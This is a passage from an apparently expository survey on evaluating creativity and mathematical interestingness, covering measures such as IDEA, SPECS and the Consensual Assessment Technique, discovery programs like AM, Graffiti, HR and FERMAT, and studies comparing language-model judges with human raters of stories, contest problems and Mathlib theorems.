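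IDEA is about a work's effect on an audience. Each person gives a liking score w from −1 to 1, and another score from 0 to 1 for how much effort they were willing to spend on understanding the work. If m is the average liking score, then

popularity = average of (1 + w) / 2

divisiveness = average of |w − m|.

If half of the audience loves a piece (+1) and half hates it (−1), its popularity is 0.5 and its divisiveness is 1. If everyone is indifferent (0), its popularity is still 0.5 but its divisiveness is 0. A panel's average rating doesn't show this difference, which would be useful to know about a theorem like the Ramanujan identity that divided Wells's readers.

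One practical weakness of the model is that it assumes an idealized audience that knows exactly how each work was made. The evaluator also needs a measure of the distance between works, to tell whether a new one is different enough to be a discovery but familiar enough for people to judge. Colton and colleagues assume such a measure exists but do not supply one.

### Stated definitions and expert agreement

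Jordanous surveyed papers on 75 supposedly creative systems and found that only a third evaluated how creative the system was. Five papers used the tripod and four used Ritchie's criteria. Many researchers had instead measured the quality of the output, which differs from creativity because a program can produce excellent imitations of Mozart without doing anything new.

Jordanous's alternative, SPECS, has three steps. The evaluator defines creativity for the kind of system in question, turns that definition into standards, and tests the system against each one. To help with the definition, Jordanous identified 694 words that appear unusually often in academic writing about creativity and grouped them into 14 components. In a trial on four programs that improvise music, GenJam was rated the most creative, and the results also showed where each program was weak. Other evaluation methods produced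 fairly similar results for the four programs, which is encouraging but weak evidence for SPECS.

The main problem with SPECS is that the evaluator chooses the definition of creativity. Jordanous criticizes Ritchie's criteria for leaving so many choices open that someone could tune them to favor a particular system. Evaluators could do the same with SPECS, though they at least have to state their definition, so others can object to it.

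Lamb (2018) questions the reliability and validity of many of the field's methods, and points out that many have little basis in the psychology of human creativity. Psychologists already had a widely used method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. It involves no definition of creativity. People make something under similar conditions, for example a collage from the same materials. Experts in the field then rate every piece for creativity, working alone and comparing the pieces with one another rather than with an absolute standard. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that researchers can check whether they are distinguishing creativity from those qualities. Jordanous reports that people find it difficult to rate creativity without a definition. Amabile believed that experts can recognize creativity without one, and that their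 agreement is the evidence that they can.

The reliability of a panel's average rating usually falls between about 0.7 and 0.9. By the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula, n judges whose ratings correlate with one another at r have a combined reliability of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average rating of ten judges reaches a reliability of 0.9 when the mean correlation between pairs of judges (r) is only about 0.47, and 0.7 when r is about 0.19. Much of this reliability comes from averaging, so one expert's ratings would be much less reliable than a panel's.

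*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer, Cole and Sexton, 2008) compared ratings of 205 poems by 10 experts and 106 nonexperts. The nonexperts were less consistent with one another, and their ratings did not match the experts'. A large crowd therefore can't simply replace a small expert panel, although averaging would make the crowd's ratings look reliable. The technique also cannot explain why experts prefer a piece, and its scores are relative to the other pieces in the set, so a 4 in one study may mean something different in another. Experts who agree may also share a prejudice, which is a serious concern when they know that a machine made some of the work.

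### Turing-style tests

Researchers can avoid that prejudice by hiding who made each work. In a Turing-style test, people try to tell human work from machine work, and the machine passes if they do no better than chance. Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins used such a test on computer-composed music. Boden proposed a looser version in which a program can also pass by producing art that people value as highly as human art.

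Pease and Colton (2011), in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, object that a test of imitation is a strange way to measure originality. People could tell a lawn decorated by a bowerbird from one decorated by a human, but that does not make the bird less creative. The test also encourages superficial tricks, such as the wobbly lines that make AARON's drawings look handmade. It rewards pastiche too, since a Photoshop filter can make a convincing Impressionist picture without any innovation.

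They also argue that hiding the author removes information people need. The poet Claire Askew wrote that one poem about childbirth would seem mediocre if a mother had written it but insightful if a man had. Someone could reply that the words are the same in both cases, which returns to the dispute about product and process.

Their last objection was that a proper Turing test would involve conversation, which no creative program could manage. An interrogator might ask for a program's best painting and an explanation of why it is good. Language models now answer such questions fluently, so the test is no longer too hard. Their fluency makes the objection about tricks more important, because a model can give plausible reasons that had no influence on how it made the picture.

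In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) tested whether ordinary readers could tell AI poems from human ones. The readers were correct 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for machine incoherence. If so, the AI poems passed as human because they were simple, and the result is weak evidence of how poets would rank them.

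### Bias against machine work

Colton described a vicious circle in which people assume that software cannot be creative, give its art low marks for that reason, and then cite the low marks as proof. Colton, Cook and colleagues argue in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops* that researchers have made this bias worse by using Turing-style comparisons. The evidence for this bias is mixed.

In an early study from 2006, David Moffat and Martin Kelly had a small group of people rate pieces of music before learning that computers had composed some of them. *A survey on the uptake of Music AI Software* reports that listeners were biased against the computer's pieces once they knew, and that the bias was stronger among musicians. The same survey describes an experiment by Hong and Curran in which 228 people gave AI art lower marks for artistic merit than human art. Knowing who had made the art did not affect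 the marks. Low scores for machine work therefore don't show bias by themselves, since the work may be worse.

A larger music study found no bias either. Metacreation Lab's *Human Bias Against AI Composed Music* reports that 163 listeners ranked ten excerpts, half of them composed by computers, and did not judge the computers' pieces more harshly after learning which they were. The study may have missed a bias, though, because listeners who had just ranked the excerpts may not have wanted to contradict themselves.

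*AI composer bias* (2022) reports that listeners liked music less when they thought an AI had composed it. In its first experiment, listeners guessed the composer, so they could have been attributing music they already disliked to a machine. Randomly assigning different labels to the same work avoids this problem. Porter and Machery did this in their second experiment, and readers who were told that a poem was by AI rated it lower on most qualities, regardless of who had written it. In music, Ansani and colleagues (2025) found that listeners rated a performance lower for quality and liking when it was labeled as AI than when it was labeled as human.

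The strongest evidence, from experiments that vary the label, suggests that the bias is real, though the null results suggest that it is not universal. An evaluator who wants to know how good the work is should hide its source. Knowing the source can also affect judgments of human work. Inglis and Aberdein found that pure mathematicians rated a proof higher when they knew it came from a famous collection.

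### Language models

Researchers still regularly use expert panels and blind comparisons to evaluate language models, including in reviews of AI chess puzzles. FACE, IDEA and SPECS are rare outside the computational creativity literature.

Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024), in *Art or Artifice?*, adapted Amabile's technique to short stories. They devised 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality and character development, and had 10 experienced writers apply them to 48 stories. Stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by language models. When language models applied the same tests, no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. The models dated from 2023, so the result is better evidence of the need to check a judge model against experts than of what current models can do.

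In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and language models to imitate award-winning authors, and had readers compare the results blind. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the model was only given a prompt. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's versions for both style and quality. But the task was imitation, so the result is consistent with Pease and Colton's objection that imitation tests do not measure originality.

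More recent judge models agree with people fairly often. *LitBench* (Fein et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of Reddit stories in which readers' votes had favored one story over the other. Guessing would pick the favored story 50% of the time. The best general-purpose model tested picked it 73% of the time, and models trained on such votes reached 78%. But the votes came from ordinary readers, and Kaufman and colleagues' results on poetry suggest that a judge trained to agree with ordinary readers may still disagree with experts.

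## How much of taste can be put into a formula or a written rubric?

Expert panels are too slow to sort thousands of conjectures, so people who build discovery programs have tried to write down a standard of taste. It can be a formula, which a computer applies by itself, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria in words that a human or machine judge must interpret. Poincaré thought that mathematicians feel beauty but can hardly state it. If he was right, any formula or rubric will leave something out.

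### Order, complexity and compression

The American mathematician George Birkhoff proposed a general formula for beauty in *Aesthetic Measure* (1933):

M = O / C,

where O is an object's order and C its complexity. For polygons, C is the number of straight lines that contain the sides, and O is a total of points for symmetry, balance and alignment with the horizontal and vertical. A square gets 6 points for order and has 4 lines, so M = 1.5, the highest score of the 90 polygons Birkhoff ranked. An ordinary rectangle has less rotational symmetry and gets 5/4 = 1.25. Birkhoff chose the points himself, and the ratio almost guarantees that simple shapes win. The psychologist Hans Eysenck later proposed multiplying order by complexity instead, which reverses the effect of complexity altogether.

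Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, made the observer part of the formula. His *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) defines an object as beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while the observer is finding shorter descriptions. For example, someone memorizing the first hundred square numbers finds the list interesting when they notice the pattern and can replace a hundred separate numbers with one short rule. Random digits are boring because their description never gets shorter, while a familiar list is boring because the observer has already shortened it as far as they can. This would explain why Le Lionnais thought Euler's identity had gone from astonishing to merely natural. But calculating a theorem's interest this way would require a model of what mathematicians already know and how they would summarize it.

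### Programs that looked for interesting mathematics

Mathematical discovery programs needed a measure they could calculate immediately. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) compared how five of these programs selected which concepts and conjectures to pursue.

The oldest was AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s. It started with 115 elementary concepts and kept a list of up to 4,000 tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and did the highest-scoring task next. The scores came from AM's 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb. A concept gained points if AM had reached it by more than one route, or if all its examples had some rare property. It lost points if AM kept looking for examples and found few. With these rules AM rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum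 of two primes.

The heuristics may account for only part of this success. Of the 43 that scored concepts, 33 only passed on interest from another source, such as a closely related concept. The user could supply that interest by stopping AM and naming a concept, after which much of the search revolved around it. Since AM could invent only about 170 concepts in a session, a few well-chosen names mattered a lot. Lenat (1983) also attributed AM's high hit rate to the close relationship between mathematics and the programming language Lisp. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs and made new ones by changing them, and a small change to such a program often produces something mathematically meaningful. Even a crude measure of interest will find good concepts if the search space is full of them. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, concluded that AM's main limitation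 was that it could not discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti had the narrower task of conjecturing inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points joined by lines). It discarded any conjecture that added nothing to its earlier ones. Suppose it had already conjectured that a quantity p is never larger than r, where r is 5 for one stored graph and 8 for another. If q is 6 for the first graph and 7 for the second, a new conjecture that p is never larger than q would pass, because it sets a tighter limit for the second graph. Another filter removed inequalities whose two sides meant nearly the same thing.

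By 2000, mathematicians had written more than 60 papers about Graffiti's conjectures, a better record than any of the other four programs had. But Fajtlowicz had chosen the quantities it used, and they were ones that graph theorists already cared about and could often compute only slowly, so any bound on them was welcome. He also removed conjectures that he could prove easily. The filters ensured that each conjecture added something new, but its subject was interesting because a mathematician had chosen it.

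Colton's HR program relied more on explicit measures. It scores a concept as novel if few others sort the known examples in the same way, and as simple if it was built from few earlier concepts. When HR conjectures that two concepts are equivalent, it measures surprise by the share of their ancestors that they do not have in common. If one concept was built from A, B and C and the other from C and D, three of the four ancestors belong to only one concept, so the surprise is 0.75. HR adds up its measures of a concept using weights that the user sets. One theorem it found is that if the divisors of a number add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. For example, 16 has five divisors, which add up to 31. Colton, Bundy and Walsh report in *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences* that the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences accepted 17 of HR's sequences. That is some evidence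 that people find them interesting, though the encyclopedia is very large and its bar is much lower than a journal's.

These programs sometimes used the same measurement in opposite ways. AM scored a concept lower for having few examples, while one of HR's measures scored it higher because a short table of examples allows concise descriptions. The concept of an even prime has only one example, the number 2. One program could discard it as nearly empty, and another could keep it for the conjecture that 2 is the only one. Colton and colleagues therefore separate what a program measures from how it uses the measurement. They also point out that a program has to score a result as soon as it appears, even though its interest may emerge only much later. Fermat's last theorem, for example, might have ended up in a textbook appendix if it had been easy to prove.

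Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, collected eight filters for identifying interesting theorems, including the number of steps in a proof, the number of symbols in a statement and how often a theorem helps to prove others. They describe the filters as speculative and "still to be validated", and propose surveying experts. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every theorem-producing program, whether it will find interesting theorems. Similarly, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print the number 7, even though a printed 7 is easy to recognize. The proof therefore leaves open whether a formula could score individual theorems.

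### Measuring theorems by compression

Recent proposals return to compression. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Malkin, 2024) proposes a goal for a machine mathematician that does not depend on people labeling theorems as interesting. It treats a library of theorems as a summary of everything provable. A theorem is worth adding if it keeps the library short and many other provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. Joining ten theorems with "and" gains nothing by this standard, because the combined statement is as long as the ten separate ones.

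They add that useful theorems may also be surprising ones. If a learner gives a statement probability p of being true, the expected surprise of finding out is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. A learner who has no idea whether the trillionth digit of π is even would give that question the maximum score, although hardly anyone cares about the answer. The other half of the proposal rules the question out, because knowing the digit helps to prove almost nothing. But nobody can list everything provable, so that half can only be approximated, such as by counting how often people use a theorem.

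Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, give two ratios that a computer can calculate for any theorem in a formal library. The one they call interest is the proxy that Gangloff tested on Mathlib:

I₀ = length of the proof / length of the statement.

A small theorem to try it on is a fact about groups that HR conjectured. A group is a set with a multiplication ∗, an identity e that changes nothing when multiplied, and an inverse a⁻¹ for every element a. The theorem is that only the identity equals its own square:

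a ∗ a = a ⇒ a = e.

A proof is

a = e ∗ a = (a⁻¹ ∗ a) ∗ a = a⁻¹ ∗ (a ∗ a) = a⁻¹ ∗ a = e.

If a⁻¹ counts as one symbol, the statement has 9 symbols and the proof has 27, so I₀ = 3.

Hardy's example of a theorem that isn't serious is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit multiples of their reversals. A proof that checks all 9,000 four-digit numbers, using ten symbols for each, has 90,000 symbols. If the statement takes 30 symbols, I₀ is 3,000, a thousand times the score of the group theorem. Letting a single command run all the checks would lower the score, but the score would then depend on which commands the proof language has.

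Aksenov and colleagues give an example of dull theorems whose long proofs no clever command can shorten. For any number k, there is a theorem saying that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. The statement can be short even for some enormous values of k, because those numbers have very short descriptions. But the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof's length must be at least roughly the square root of k. The ratio of proof length to statement length can therefore be arbitrarily large, even though each theorem is just a curiosity.

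The other ratio, T₀, is called taste. It is the length of a theorem and its proof with every definition expanded into the most basic terms, divided by their length as written. It is high when definitions save a lot of writing. Some dull theorems also score high on this ratio. Mathlib's theorem that zero is infinitesimal is trivial, but the definitions behind it are deep. The theorem takes 8 tokens (the words and symbols of the code) to write and about 3.6 × 10³¹ basic terms when expanded, so its T₀ is about 4.5 × 10³⁰.

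To correct for this, Aksenov and colleagues suggest adapting PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by their links. A random walk through the library usually moves from a theorem to one that its proof uses, but sometimes jumps to a theorem chosen with probability proportional to a blend of I₀ and T₀. A theorem's score is the share of time the walk spends there, which favors theorems used to prove other high-scoring theorems. This only partly solves the problem, because a curiosity with an enormous I₀ would still receive most of the jumps unless the settings prevented it.

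The evidence for the general idea is that definitions compress Mathlib a great deal. Each additional layer of definitions roughly doubles a theorem's expanded length, and the longest expansion has about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. But Mathlib consists of mathematics that people thought worth formalizing, so its high compression does not show that dull mathematics compresses less. Aksenov and colleagues say that a systematic comparison with human judgments of interest remains to be done. Gangloff's test suggests that the proof-to-statement ratio tracks mathematicians' choices, but loosely.

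### Letting a language model write the formula

If no hand-written formula works well, a computer can search for a better one. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment built for this purpose. Like HR, it has rules for making new definitions from old ones (nine) and for forming conjectures (four), along with an automatic prover. A short Python program scores how interesting each concept is, given the theory so far, and the scores guide which rule FERMAT applies next and to which concept.

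EvoAbstract searches for a good scoring program by a kind of artificial evolution. In each round, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the highest-scoring programs so far and writes variations on them. Each new program guides 16 attempts to build a theory, and earns a point whenever an attempt reaches an item on a fixed list. For number theory, the list has 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a textbook, and for arithmetic in a finite system of 27 elements, it has 67. Every eight rounds, the language model also picks out useful pieces of the successful programs and stores them for reuse. Without this step, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier method from Google DeepMind.

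The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second attempt, from three different starting points.

| How concepts were scored | Zero and "next number" | Basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen at random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| HR's simplicity measure alone | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 programs written by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
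| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The best hand-coded measure preferred concepts that took few steps to build. Starting from basic arithmetic, EvoAbstract found 2.8 times as many listed items as that measure, but starting from zero it found only 17% more. Storing pieces of programs helped only with basic arithmetic, and even there the four runs varied so much that the small lead over FunSearch means little. Tsoukalas and colleagues think the stored pieces sped up the search at first and later made the programs too alike.

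HR's novelty measure did no better than random choice, but this may not be a fair test of it. The formula printed by Tsoukalas and colleagues gives a higher score to a concept that shares its examples with many others, which is the reverse of HR's definition. The comparison also favors the evolved programs over HR's measures in general, because the search rewarded the programs for finding the same items that the final test counted, while HR's measures were never tuned to that list.

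No mathematician judged the results. A concept counted as interesting only if it was on the list, so a new one would have received no credit, however good it was. The experiment shows that a search can learn to rediscover some textbook concepts, but even the best programs overrated equality and produced many redundant statements about it.

### How much programs and rubrics capture

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's preferences can be written down. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments. It has 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. The judgments are all choices people actually made. They come from gatekeepers, such as the maintainers who accept or reject contributions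 to Mathlib, from experts who pick prizewinners, and from crowds, such as the users who vote on answers at the question-and-answer site Mathematics Stack Exchange.

For each task they built three predictors, each with access to everything the one before it had:

- The first uses only programs, which check things like whether a proof compiles or how long a text is.
- The second adds criteria in words, which a language model scores after reading the text.
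- The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, with the criterion scores attached.

If the third predictor beats the second, the difference is the part of the preference that the criteria missed. Spangher and colleagues divide this difference by the third predictor's margin over guessing. For votes on Reddit short stories, the second predictor, which uses the criteria, reached an AUROC of 0.665, and the third, the fully trained model, reached 0.792. Guessing gives 0.5, so the criteria captured 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%, of the fully trained model's margin and missed 43%.

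This comparison depends on the quality of the criteria, so the researchers searched for them extensively. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria from examples, then had a language model reword each criterion so that its scores were consistent. They also removed features that predicted people's choices without reflecting quality, such as the time of day of a post. After these corrections, they still estimated the missing share for the Reddit stories at 34% to 43%.

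To estimate the value of criteria they had not found, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If most of the animals in a trap belong to known species, few species are probably left to find. Let μ be the share of proposals in the last round of searching that were new, and G the improvement in prediction from that round. The value of everything still undiscovered is then at most about

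G × μ / (1 − μ).

If the last round of a search raised the AUROC by 0.004 and a fifth of the criteria it proposed were new, further searching should add no more than 0.004 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.001. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668. The method assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so a rare but very important criterion would make the estimated limit too low. Spangher and colleagues tested the estimate at 30 early stopping points across seven of their searches, and the later gains stayed within the limit every time.

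In mathematics, programs and written criteria together captured between 74% and 92% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. Programs alone captured much less. Checks for correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted on Mathematics Stack Exchange, with an AUROC of at most 0.55, while written criteria reached about 0.65. One of the most useful criteria was that the argument be brief, inevitable and clear, which is close to what Hardy wanted from a proof.

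These percentages cover only what the trained model could predict. If criteria with an AUROC of 0.655 miss 26% of that, the trained model reaches only about 0.71, which leaves much of what determines people's choices unexplained. The choices also reflect more than aesthetic judgment. People accept an answer partly because it solves their problem, and a maintainer may turn down an elegant contribution because it doesn't fit the library's plans.

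Peer review and fiction had the largest gaps, at 34% to 39%. The criteria worked better than expected for humor, capturing about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on Reddit jokes. For stories, they captured all of the predictable preference in experts' best-of lists but only 57% in the crowd's ratings. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46).

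### Is the missing part tacit?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that some of it belongs to groups, whose norms change too often for anyone to write them down. The larger gaps for crowds fit this account, but Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They define the gap as what their criteria failed to predict, and support the tacit explanation only by ruling out others.

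Tests ruled out several explanations for the gap. Better wording added at most 0.05 to the AUROC, and an ideal judge model would add an estimated 0.031 at most. More flexible ways of combining the criteria did not help. Memory of famous texts is unlikely to explain the gap, which was no larger for texts the model could have seen in its original training than for later ones. Separate criteria for each subfield also made little difference, which counts against the explanation that the gap comes from averaging over groups with opposite tastes.

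The hardest explanation to exclude seems to be that people can state the missing criteria but the judge model can't apply them. Two annotators read 50 texts per task that the trained model had scored high and the criteria had scored low. Where they could say what set the texts apart, they mentioned clear writing, a twist at the end and, in about a sixth of all cases, novelty. Novelty is easy to state as a criterion, but a judge that reads one text at a time can't check it, whereas a model trained on thousands of texts from the same field has learned something about what is common there. Missing context may therefore explain part of the gap. However, when Spangher and colleagues added what the annotators had noticed to the criteria, they closed no more than 0.025 of the gap, though the judge may just have applied those criteria badly too.

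The study's criteria came from existing guidance and from language models, and no expert wrote a rubric for it. A number theorist who has refereed papers for thirty years might name criteria that neither source contains. Comparing such a rubric with the automatic ones would better test what mathematicians can put into words.

### Choosing by the stated criteria

The gap matters when someone uses a rubric to choose. Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts from which people had picked a favorite, such as the answers to one question, and had the criteria-based model and the fully trained model each pick one. On Mathematics Stack Exchange, the fully trained model picked the accepted answer 6.7 percentage points more often. It also did better in 13 of the 16 tasks where they could make this comparison.

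They then looked for something like Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Language models wrote 18 responses to each prompt, and the trained model and the criteria-based model each ranked these together with human responses. On average, the trained model's favorite fell at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, while the criteria-based model's favorite fell at about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking. So selecting by the stated criteria did worse on the unstated preference than selecting by the unstated preference did on the stated criteria. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based model chose a scene full of dialogue and rising tension, while the trained model chose a quiet first-person account with a stronger voice.

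Some of this asymmetry follows from how the models were built. The trained model receives the criterion scores as part of its input, so its favorites will tend to satisfy the criteria, while the criteria-based model receives only those scores. Nobody rated the generated texts, so the result shows that the two models disagree, but not whether readers would notice a loss in quality. The trained model still scored the criteria-based model's favorite above average. But picking the best of about 20 texts optimizes for the score only mildly compared with training a system on it, which Spangher and colleagues left for later work.

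## Do language models and mathematicians find the same mathematics interesting?

Discovery programs often ask a language model which conjectures or problems to keep, usually without training it on mathematicians' choices. Two studies have compared models' judgments with people's. Mishra and colleagues used ratings of contest problems, and Gangloff used the theorems that mathematicians had singled out in formal libraries and papers. In both studies, models agreed with people fairly well when the items differed a lot, but much less well when choosing among similar machine-written items.

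### Ratings of contest problems

Mishra and colleagues took eight problems from American school contests and wrote a variant of each, for instance by changing the numbers or removing a step. In one problem, Lucius counts backward by 7s from 100, and the solver has to find his tenth number, or his fifth in the variant. The researchers added two controls, a system of equations meant to be interesting and "What is 28 + 13?", for a total of 18 items. Each of the 63 participants rated both controls and one version of every contest problem, so each version got about 31 ratings. The researchers told people to take part only if they found math problems interesting, and let them interpret "interesting" however they wished.

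Twelve language models rated the same items under nearly the same instructions. The R² between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. The R² between two random halves of the human panel was 0.72, which the best model could exceed because half a panel gives noisier averages than a whole one. Corrected for panel size, the noise ceiling is about 0.92, so 0.78 is good but still some way below it.

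Eighteen items are very few for this purpose, and the controls make agreement easier. Suppose a model and the panel both give 28 + 13 a score of 10, and their scores for the other 17 items each average 60, with a standard deviation of 10, but are unrelated. The R² would still be about 0.34, only because both scored the sum low. The variants also make the items less independent, since someone who finds Lucius's tenth number boring will probably find his fifth boring too.

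Even if all 18 items were independent, the 95% confidence interval for R² would run from about 0.50 to 0.91 for the best model and from about 0.11 to 0.77 for the worst. The study is decent evidence that models share people's broad sense of which contest problems are dull, but weak evidence about which models do so best.

### Spread, difficulty and reasons

A model can match people's average ratings without matching how much they disagree. To compare whole sets of ratings, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the ratings in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. If the sets are the same size, one can sort each from lowest to highest, pair the ratings in order, and average the gaps. Suppose five people rate a problem 20, 40, 50, 70 and 90, and a model that rates it five times gives 52, 53, 54, 55 and 56. Both averages are 54, but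 the gaps are 32, 13, 4, 15 and 34, so the distance is 19.6.

Two halves of the human panel were 9.5 points apart on average. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from the panel, DeepSeek R1 was 16.4, GPT-5 was 21.2 and o3 was 21.9. These distances don't measure spread alone, because a model that rated everything 15 points too high would also be far from the panel. But *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives other evidence that models avoid extreme ratings. It compared models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings, and found that the models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale while experts used its extremes.

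Much of Mistral 7B's humanlike spread was random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a model's answers, and lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 increased this model's distance from the panel from 12.4 to 19.0. Pooling ratings from different models matched the panel more closely. Three Mistral models and o3 together came within 9.07 points of the panel, and the distance was about the same when Mishra and colleagues chose pools using some of the problems and tested them on the others. However, the models in a pool may not differ for the same reasons that people do.

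Whether this matters depends on how the ratings are used. Someone choosing exercises for a class would want to know if half the students will be bored. A program choosing which conjecture to pursue needs a good ranking, and a judge that gives the same answer every time can provide one.

Models' ratings of interest were also more closely correlated with their ratings of difficulty than people's were, with an R² of 0.96 for o3 and 0.86 for GPT-5. But this correlation doesn't explain which models agreed with people about interest. The Mistral family agreed best, even though two of its three models had an R² of 0.87 or more.

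Reasoning models wrote longer chains of reasoning about the contest problems they rated more interesting, but this link disappeared on the harder Olympiad problems. The models' ratings of interest and difficulty were almost interchangeable on the contest problems, so the longer reasoning there could reflect difficulty rather than interest.

Mishra and colleagues surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a problem interesting. The competitors rated the importance of 11 factors, such as a surprising result or an elegant solution, and their ratings of each factor covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". When the researchers asked each model 50 times, most models gave only one or two different ratings per factor. This compares 48 different people with repeated answers from one model, so it is better evidence about variety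 than about whether the model's reasons are good.

The competitors also each rated four past problems, but most problems got only one or two ratings, too few to compare with a model's. They chose their reasons for finding a problem interesting from a list that did not include difficulty. The most common reasons were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated theorems, and an elegant solution.

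### Problems that models wrote

Mishra and colleagues then had three models write 30 contest problems each. They discarded 12 invalid problems, all by Mistral 7B. Thirty new participants, who didn't know that models had written the problems, rated 24 of the rest. The three models' problems averaged 59, 62 and 63 out of 100, with no significant difference between them. The highest-rated problem, at 82.6, was to count the four-digit numbers whose digits in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions.

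Models did much worse at predicting these ratings. The highest correlation with people's ratings was 0.336 (R² = 0.11), and the models that had agreed with people about human-written problems did no better than the others. Mishra and colleagues suggest that models may write different kinds of problems from people, and the two sets do form separate clusters on a map of the problems' wording.

Another possible explanation is that all 24 problems were attempts at something interesting, with no plainly dull ones like 28 + 13, so there was less real variation to predict. Each problem also had only 15 ratings, which made the averages noisier. A correlation of 0.336 on 24 problems is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.65. But a program that writes problems and keeps the best ones would choose from a set like this, so low agreement would be a practical problem for it whatever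 the cause.

Mishra and colleagues first presented their study at a workshop in 2025, and none of the 12 models is newer than that. Current models may do better, particularly on the problems that models wrote.

### Theorems that mathematicians singled out

Gangloff judged which theorems mathematicians find interesting by looking at which ones they had singled out, instead of using ratings. Mathlib contains 237,115 theorems written by hand. Contributors had marked 3,205 as main results, and 1,684 had a name in their documentation. Others appeared on one of four lists, such as a list of a hundred famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.

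For each theorem, Gangloff calculated 15 features that are available as soon as it is proved. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how much it differs from earlier results. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement and its depth, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results it relies on. Gangloff converted each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so a proof in algebra counts as long only if it is long for algebra.

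The next step was to find how much weight a group of people, such as the curators of lists, gives to each feature. If φ₁ to φ₁₅ are a theorem's features and w₁ to w₁₅ are the group's weights, the probability that the group singles out the theorem is

1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁φ₁ + … + w₁₅φ₁₅)),

where b depends on how often the group singles out anything. A positive weight means that the group favors theorems with a high value of that feature, other things equal. Gangloff fitted the weights on some files of the library and tested them on others.

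The judge model, Qwen2.5-32B (released in 2024), was given each theorem's statement with the name hidden and rated the theorem from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). The table gives the AUROC of each way of ranking theorems within a subfield.

| What ranks the theorems | Marked as main result | On a curated list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
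| Depth of the proof alone | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Judge model, reading the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

A simple weighted sum therefore did slightly better than a large language model, and the two combined did better than either alone. The comparison was unfair because the model had not seen the proofs. When Gangloff gave it the proofs for about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on the curated lists.

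Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. Simple recognition of famous statements is a less likely explanation, because the lead was about as large for the undergraduate curriculum as for the landmark theorems, and the judge had no such lead on named theorems. Quaresma and colleagues say some theorems are interesting for "global reasons". Gödel's theorems, for example, are interesting because of their role in mathematics and logic, which a description of the proof doesn't include.

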